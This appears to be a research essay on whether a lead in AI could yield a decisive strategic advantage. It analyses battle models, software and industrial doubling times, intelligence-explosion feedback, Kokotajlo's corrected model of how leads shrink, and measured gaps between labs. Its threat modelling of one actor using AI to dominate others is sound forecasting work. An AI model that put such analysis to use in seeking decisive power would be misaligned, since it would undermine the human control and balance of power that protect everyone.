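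A simple model of battle gives some idea of what different ratios would be worth after that. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that if all the units on each side can fire at all the units on the other, a force's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. If the weapons are equally good, a force R times as large as its opponent can destroy it and still have a fraction √(1 − 1/R²) of its own units left. The larger force would lose 40% of its units if it were 1.25 times as large, 13% if twice as large and 3% if four times as large.

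Better weapons help less than greater numbers in this model. A side outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to match its opponent, and a side outnumbered eight to one needs weapons 64 times as effective. A leader with a large advantage only in quality could therefore still be vulnerable to a large coalition. The model leaves out hiding, fortification and surrender, so it describes an open battle better than a whole war.

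Actual wars do not suggest a fixed threshold. Kokotajlo estimates that when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, yet he ruled it about three years later. Cortés had steel weapons and horses, but he also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the population he was fighting.

The United States had far more money and much better technology than the Taliban when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but this enormous advantage did not give it lasting control. Most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war with the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989. The United States quickly overthrew the Taliban government, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Kokotajlo accepted this as a fair example, though he wasn't sure what it implied for AI. It suggests at least that an advantage large enough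 to win every battle may be too small for domination if the loser can keep resisting for 20 years.

Kokotajlo has since gone further, arguing that if everything moves 100 times faster, a six-month lead should be equivalent to about 50 years of military technology, enough for a country as small as Israel to defeat the United States. This requires that progress averaged 100 times the normal speed over those six months and that the smaller country had time to build the weapons. In *AI 2027*, the leader's research multiplier rises from 25 in August to 2,000 in December, so a six-month lead becomes worth 50 years of progress in AI software only around the scenario's final milestone.

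## How short could doubling times become?

World output has probably never doubled in less than about 15 years. In the historical estimates that Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses, the fastest doubling ended in 1977, and the next two took 23 and 19 years. At that pace, a lead of a few months gives almost no advantage.

AI software improves much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. The estimates it collects for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, or one doubling every four to nine months.

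AI companies kept up this pace by adding people and chips. Each year, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. Without such growth, software progress would accelerate only if AI took over the research and its contribution rose faster than improvements became harder to find.

### The feedback condition for software

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the pace of progress depends on how much software efficiency improves when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. If doubling the number of researchers then more than doubles efficiency again, progress speeds up.

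Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Over time, each doubling of research labour produces r = λ/β doublings of efficiency.

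If research is fully automated, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table shows what different values of r would imply if λ is 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | never happens |
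| 1 | the same | never happens |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 7 |

An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for a dramatic acceleration. If r is 1.2, software would have to become a million times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 130 times more efficient if r is 1.9.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but warn that these estimates rest on limited data. They calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it down.

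In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought researchers Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far the process would go before software improvements ran out. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

These odds depend on how much more efficient software can become, which nobody knows. Davidson interviewed people about ways to exceed the efficiency of the human brain and asked them to guess how large the gains would be. He later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. But widening the range in both directions would also make it more likely that the improvements run out early.

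### Do more researchers need more chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. If a company suddenly had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and chips are equally important to begin with, and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never raise it above twice its original level.

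Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used more of it per researcher. The size of that increase gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers could easily substitute for chips.

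But the companies were also training much larger models, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have caused such an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

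The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction matters little, but they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time.

AI researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think AI might get better at this. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in large training runs. If so, better algorithms might soon stop helping a company that can't add chips. They also suggest, more optimistically, that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year.

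Training time could also be a constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a company can train a new model from scratch. The company can improve an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows by how much.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only general human oversight, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

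None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI is also uneven at research. It often beats people at optimisation problems that take them a day or more, but it still fails debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

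Cunningham and colleagues try most directly to check whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points. They assume that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency once. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which means each point must increase effort by roughly 15%.

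To estimate how much a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the time of the earlier model found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, which isn't enough to keep the loop going.

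The survey answers probably exaggerate the benefit. If AI only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. Engineers are also only one input to research, so making them more productive increases total research effort by a smaller proportion.

However, the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would be about 8%, and the survey's 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI research falls far short of the threshold, though it supports the more modest claim that nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes on more of the work.

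The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests why doubling times might take a while to shorten. In it, better AI does more research per chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Both effects matter because the tasks depend on one another. If AI did more research per chip but people still had to choose every research direction, progress would be limited by how quickly they could choose. The model leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments.

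Even if the loop starts to sustain itself, it might produce only a short burst of progress. If the code that runs on a company's chips is 50% efficient, AI can double its efficiency only once. AI might also become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as quickly at running a business or planning a war. A leader's software could then double every few weeks while the leader's power grew much more slowly.

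### Factories that build factories

Physical industry can grow without new ideas, but at present it needs more workers to do so. If an economy doubled its factories, it would have nobody to run the extra ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment.

If factories could also make their own workers, as robots and AI chips, this limit would disappear. A set of mines, power stations, factories and robots could build a second set, and the two sets could then build two more. The doubling time would be the time such a system takes to build a copy of itself.

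Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the doubling time from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that robots replace all the workers and that technology otherwise stays the same. An economy that reinvested everything would double its physical output in roughly a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build things. If half the output went to consumers, output would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change the doubling time.

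This is the best-grounded estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow, because it uses real data about what industries need. But it assumes full automation and an economy that has already switched from making consumer goods to making machines. Binder thinks the first doubling would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and then again in two more years.

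Forethought expects growth under full automation to be superexponential, so doubling times would keep getting shorter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the economic reason for expecting growth to accelerate. They describe output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is now the level of technology in the whole economy and K is capital, including robots and AI. The exponent β, which has a different meaning from the β in the software model, says how much output rises when capital grows and technology doesn't. If twice as many factories and robots produce twice as much, β is 1.

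Growth becomes superexponential if r + β is above 1, where r is the number of doublings of technology that each doubling of research input produces. If β is 1, any positive r is enough. Using estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find across the economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if β were as low as 0.68. For software, r alone has to exceed 1, because a second copy of the same algorithm adds nothing. This is consistent with Davidson and MacAskill's view, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for industry than for software.

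### Could industry double in weeks?

Forethought suggests that physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons why doubling times could fall well below a year. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $200,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in six months, and better technology would make it cheaper. Some living things also reproduce much faster than factories. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes.

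A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. The payback time depends on today's wages, which would fall for any job that robots could do in large numbers. The robot's owner also can't use its earnings to buy another robot until someone has built the factory, power station and mine needed to supply it.

Organisms show that physics allows complex machinery to copy itself in days or hours. But duckweed and bacteria grow this quickly only when surrounded by water, nutrients and energy in a form they can use immediately, while a robot factory has to smelt ore and make chips. To grow as fast as duckweed, industry would probably need a different way of making things, such as synthetic biology or atomically precise manufacturing, rather than faster versions of existing factories.

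The interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* gives a more cautious figure of a few months per doubling, also based on how fast organisms reproduce. Its energy figures show that such growth would soon reach a limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, while people use on the order of 10^13. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would supply 1,000 to 2,000 times today's energy use, and capturing much more would risk overheating the planet.

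A thousandfold increase in energy use is only ten doublings. If energy use grows along with output, an economy would reach this limit in ten years by doubling every year, or in less than three months by doubling every week. After that, it could keep growing only by using less energy per unit of output or by moving into space. Growth could still be very fast, but the fastest growth would be brief.

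Other constraints would apply much sooner. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the current doubling time for robot production at about three years. A shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Binder's scenario involves tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, at least 20 times that annual limit if they were all humanoid. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit, but they will have to build new factories first.

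Minerals look like a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

### The economists' case against explosive growth

Most economists expect much less. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in a widely cited analysis that AI would add only about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023. Still, there is little sign of an acceleration so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

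Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as growth of 30% a year, enough to double output in about two years and eight months. The best-known is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. If every building needs a human inspector, robots can't put up more buildings than people can inspect.

Such bottlenecks limit the economy's eventual size more than its initial growth rate. Binder gives the example of an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. If all the workers displaced from the other tasks could move to that one, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, which would take more than 11 years at 30% a year. His argument is less convincing if the remaining task needs a rare skill, or if the scarce input is something like land that extra workers can't supply.

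Physical capital is a more serious bottleneck. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. Without robots or better technology, AI could therefore produce about two doublings of output before growth stalled. Longer explosive growth depends on automating physical work as well.

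*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. But the example assumes that an hour of physical work takes nearly 300 times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for an entire human brain, and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as AI computing capacity has recently, the gap would shrink from 80 years to about 14. Robots may well arrive later than AGI, but this example is no reason to expect a delay of decades.

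Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that, at 2023 prices, the computing power to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. If AI with that much computing power could do a typical American worker's job, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by over 30% a year, even with no further technological progress. This growth figure leaves out depreciation. Their cost estimate is based on AI chips running for three years, and replacing a third of them every year would absorb much of that growth.

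Regulation could stop explosive growth or slow it for years. In the United States, local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Shulman and Binder reply that some country would allow the construction because the profits and military advantages would be so great, and Shulman points to how quickly Dubai built. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a lasting ban would probably need worldwide coordination. But one permissive country might not be enough for explosive growth, since it would still need chips and machine tools from abroad.

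Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that most of the objections are unlikely to be decisive, often because nobody has shown that they rule out growth as fast as 30% a year. They still think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not. Their models have never been tested in an economy where machines can replace people at nearly everything.

### Which doubling times are plausible?

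| What doubles | Doubling time | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 4 to 9 months | Well supported by the recent trend, while companies keep adding researchers and chips |
| Software efficiency | A few weeks | Contested, because it needs r well above 1 and enough chips for experiments |
| Physical output | 1 to 2 years | Well supported if robots can do all the work, but whether and when they will is contested |
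| Physical output | A few months | Speculative, because it needs much better production technology |
| Physical output | A few weeks or less | Highly speculative, with organisms as the main evidence |

An economy that doubled every year would be growing more than ten times as fast as the world economy ever has. Even so, a six-month lead would make it only 1.4 times as large as an otherwise identical rival, and it would need a lead of more than three years to produce ten times as much. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive through software if the contested estimates are right, but it could be decisive through industrial output alone only if the speculative estimates are right too.

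## Does a lead shrink when everyone speeds up?

When everything moves ten times faster, a three-year lead gives a bigger advantage only if it still lasts three years. In his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a leading AI project could keep its lead for several years while the rest of the world sped up too. A few months later, he realised that this step contained a mistake. He explains it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he recommends that the forum LessWrong leave the original post out of its review of the best posts of 2019. Many readers had criticised this step, but as far as he can tell, none had found the mistake.

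### Ideas and years

In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use all public ideas plus the ones it has hoarded. The more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leading project therefore tends to get further ahead in ideas, and Kokotajlo had assumed that it would also keep its lead in clock time.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, a lead measured in years doesn't shrink when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 3,000 ideas and finds 100 a year, while the follower has 2,700 and is therefore about three years behind. By the time the leader has 30,000 ideas and finds 1,000 a year, the follower has 27,000. The lead has grown from 300 ideas to 3,000, but it is still three years at the new pace, because the follower speeds up just as much as the leader did, three years later.

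Now suppose that nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which the follower can use too. Only the remaining tenth can widen the gap. Say the lead has grown from 300 ideas to 330 by the time the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year. The follower can now gain 330 ideas in four months. At tenfold speed, four months produce roughly as much progress as three years did before, but Kokotajlo's argument needed the lead to be worth thirty years of progress at the old speed.

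He illustrates this by adding a strong wind to his example of two cars on a ramp. The wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The gap between the cars still grows slightly, but the second car no longer has to reach the same point on the ramp before it speeds up. It soon moves so fast that it can cover the gap in a fraction of the time.

Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century. The leader could attract talent and investment more easily, collect more data from its users, and lobby for regulations that hold back competitors. But he thinks these advantages would have to be very strong to make up for the shrinking lead.

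### How much depends on the in-house share

Most cases fall between these two. What matters is the in-house share, meaning the fraction of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps secret. Call this share s. In the model, the ideas lead grows at s times the percentage rate at which the leader's whole stock of ideas grows. If progress becomes N times as fast, the leads therefore change as follows:

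New ideas lead = old ideas lead × N^s

New clock-time lead = old clock-time lead × N^(s−1)

The formulas assume that the follower is as good at research as the leader was when it had the same ideas, and that the lead is small compared with the total stock of ideas. The table applies them to a lead of 300 ideas, or three years, after progress speeds up tenfold.

| In-house share | Ideas lead | Clock-time lead | Equivalent lead at the old pace |
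|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 380 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 30% | 600 | 7 months | 6 years |
| 50% | 950 | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| 70% | 1,500 | 18 months | 15 years |
| 90% | 2,400 | 29 months | 24 years |
| 100% | 3,000 | 36 months | 30 years |

With a 10% share, the lead in ideas grows a little more than in the 330-idea example, but the result is much the same. Even with a 90% share, the leader falls short of the 30-year equivalent.

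If progress speeds up more, the leader needs a smaller share of its progress to be in-house. At a hundred times the old pace, a three-year lead is equivalent to 30 years if that share is half. A one-year lead would need about 74%, and a six-month lead about 89%. So the mistake weakens Kokotajlo's argument most at the slow end of the range he took from Christiano, and when the leader starts only a few months ahead.

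This is why some readers thought he had retracted too much. One commenter argued that the correction changes how long a lead has to be but doesn't refute the claim that a gradual takeoff can produce a decisive advantage. Another pointed out that a very large initial lead could still become a decisive advantage. In the model, a project that starts ten years ahead needs an in-house share of just under half, even if progress speeds up only tenfold.

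Kokotajlo agreed that his claim still held, since he had said only that a gradual takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage. But he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is distributed, the faster the leader's clock-time lead shrinks. He still guessed that a decisive advantage was more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change, partly because he expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research.

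*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same shrinking effect to predict that developers with smaller budgets will catch up, assuming that better algorithms, data and hardware benefit everyone. According to the paper, secret innovations could slow the followers down a lot, but the followers should still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. In the formulas too, if progress keeps speeding up, the clock-time lead eventually becomes negligible unless the leader keeps 100% of its progress secret. But a leader that can win a war within a year only needs its lead to last that long.

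### Would 30% of the research be enough?

In his review, Kokotajlo suggests that a single company could still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gives no calculation for this figure.

The table assumes two equally good projects, one of which started earlier, so its 30% row is not good evidence against the suggestion. A company that did 30% of the relevant research would probably be doing much more than any single rival, so it could pull ahead and keep widening its lead even if they started level.

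Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year. The leader makes 30 and the second-best project makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. Everyone else publishes the remaining 60, so the leader gains 90 discoveries a year and the second project gains 70. If research speeds up while this split stays the same, the second project's total will approach seven-ninths of the leader's. The leader will stay ahead, but never with much more than 1.3 times as many discoveries.

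If the other projects published only 20 of their 60 discoveries, the leader would gain 50 ideas a year and the second project 30. The leader's total would then approach 1.7 times the second project's. The value of doing 30% of the world's research therefore depends heavily on how much of the other 70% is public.

The answer also depends on which ideas the leader has. One commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single, very important capability. He expected progress to come in bursts, as projects found the easy ideas in one area and then moved to another. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts might average out and leave the projects fairly even. An advantage of 1.3 times could still be decisive if the ideas the other projects lacked included, say, a reliable defence against nuclear missiles.

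### Which lead gives power?

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the ideas lead instead of the clock-time lead. The mistake would then matter much less, because the ideas lead grows in every row of the table. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He thought a better model could probably start from the ideas lead. Historical data would support such a model if they showed that the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

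However, a fixed number of secret ideas may become less valuable as the two sides have more ideas in common. An army with 300 inventions that its enemy lacks has a large advantage if the two sides have 1,000 others in common, and probably a smaller one if they have 100,000. The ratio of the leader's ideas to the follower's accounts for this.

In Kokotajlo's model, growth is exponential, so this ratio stays constant if all progress is in-house and shrinks otherwise. Superexponential growth is better for the leader. By the same calculation, the percentage gap on the hyperbolic path widens if the in-house share is above one half and shrinks if it is below. A leader that gets most of its ideas from outside would therefore lose relative advantage even during an explosive acceleration.

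### Why AI-run research could raise the share

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow once AI does all AI research. This is roughly Kokotajlo's all-in-house case. But the conclusion doesn't follow from automation alone, because automated research can be public too. If AI made everyone's research 100 times as fast and everyone kept publishing the same fraction of it, the leader's in-house share would not change.

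The leader's share rises only if its own research speeds up more than the supply of ideas from outside. If the leader starts with a 10% share, its output has to grow nine times as much as the outside supply to reach 50%, and 81 times as much to reach 90%.

AI could cause this because a company can use a new system before anyone else has it. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top human researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could already run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The extra researchers would all work for one company, and Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might not see how far the automation had gone.

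The company might also stop sharing its research. In 2019, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff while continuing to use public research. If the followers also went quiet, there would be less public research to use, so the in-house share would rise. That would slow the leader down, but it would also give the followers less help catching up.

Selling access to AI tends to shrink the leader's advantage, because rivals can use it in their own research. In a 2025 discussion of Forethought's argument about outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo predicted that a leader with superintelligent AI would keep its best systems for itself and sell the second-best. Rivals would then speed up too, but by less than the leader.

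*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models two effects separately. Each laboratory's AI improves that laboratory's research, and some of the gain transfers to the other laboratories. In one scenario, three laboratories share little, and the leader's internal feedback is just strong enough to sustain itself. Small differences between the laboratories then build up over successive rounds of development, and their capabilities gradually diverge.

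In another scenario, none of the three could sustain the feedback alone, but they share enough that together they can. This group reaches both AGI and superintelligence sooner than the closed laboratories, even though it puts in 20% less research effort. Secrecy may therefore have a disadvantage that Kokotajlo's model leaves out, since a leader that shares nothing cannot benefit from improvements that others could have made to its ideas. But Burtsev chose the strengths of these effects for illustration, so the scenarios do not indicate which case is more likely.

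### Measuring the share

The nearest thing to a measurement is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compares the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimates how much of the difference came from computing power, from techniques that spread across the field, and from techniques specific to one company.

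Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, shared techniques contributed 0.7 points on the paper's scale and company-specific techniques contributed 0.3. The company-specific share of technical progress would then be about 30%. For small models that reach a fixed, modest score, the figures were 0.7 and 0.8, so the company-specific share would be just over half.

These shares are very rough. The 0.3 points are the difference between the estimated company effects for OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Features of the individual models lowered GPT-4.5's relative score by 1.3 points, more than shared and company-specific techniques together raised it. The method would also count a secret technique as shared progress if several companies had discovered it separately. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through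 a problem at length before answering, so they don't cover the newest training methods or the recent automation of research.

Computing power contributed 2.9 points, far more than either kind of technique. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. Kokotajlo's model tracks only ideas, but chips are also private in the sense that two companies can't use the same one at once. A leader that develops only a small share of its ideas in-house might therefore keep its lead by buying more chips.

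To tell which case applies, researchers would need to know how much a leading company's progress would slow without new ideas from outside, and how much a follower's would. The companies could estimate this by recording where the improvements in each new model came from. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much research AI does, how companies divide their spending between people and computing power, and how fast algorithms improve. Those figures would show whether a company's research was speeding up, but not how much it depended on outside ideas. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the quantities that still need measuring.

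Researchers could indirectly test how large the in-house share is by tracking the measured gaps between laboratories. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month lead would shrink to about three months with an in-house share of 10%, but only to about five and a half months with a share of 90%. This would work only if the laboratories' relative computing power stayed about the same, since a follower could also close the gap by buying more chips.

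## How large are the leads in AI today?

Most measured leads in AI are a few months long. The leading American laboratory changes often, and the best Chinese models are usually between three and nine months behind the best American ones. But these figures mostly compare released models. It's harder to measure what companies keep to themselves and how much computing power each can use.

### The leading laboratories

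Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has changed 17 times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

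A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it sometimes replaces its own leading model with a better one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini held the record from September 2024 until OpenAI's o1 replaced it in December. Google didn't take the lead until the end of March 2025, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months.

The same page reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses that rate to convert differences in points into months for models from early 2026, based on scores that Epoch AI published in May.

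| Company | Model | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |

Each score could be off by several points in either direction, so the order of the four American companies could easily be wrong. Still, none of them led the other three by much more than the time between major releases.

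### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through a website or programming interface. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between China and the United States.

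Epoch estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

This method favors the follower, whose score only has to be statistically hard to distinguish from an older leader's. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 index points, which takes about seven months to cover at 14 points a year. The same data can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months.

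Leads are hard to measure partly because companies release models only every few weeks or months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, from November. Its lag is six and a half months if measured from GPT-5 Pro and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers instead to fit a smooth trend to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

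Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag was longest, at 14 months, just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and the shortest lag was four months.

A lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows each day until the follower releases something better, then drops. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on a broad index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

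### Different tests, different lags

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, presented its V4 Pro model in April 2026 as roughly equal to American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models at mathematics but did much worse at abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. The article warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

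*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July 2026 that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

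AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, with the longer lag on the longer task. It treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan. It also warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these results.

Most benchmarks don't test the capabilities that could make an advantage decisive, such as weapons design or automated research. A rival four months behind on general benchmarks might be much further behind in one of these areas, or might be ahead.

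### What the measurements miss

Companies do not always release their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places the model about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of hacking benchmarks. Anyone comparing only public models during that period would have missed a lead as long as the usual lag between China and the United States.

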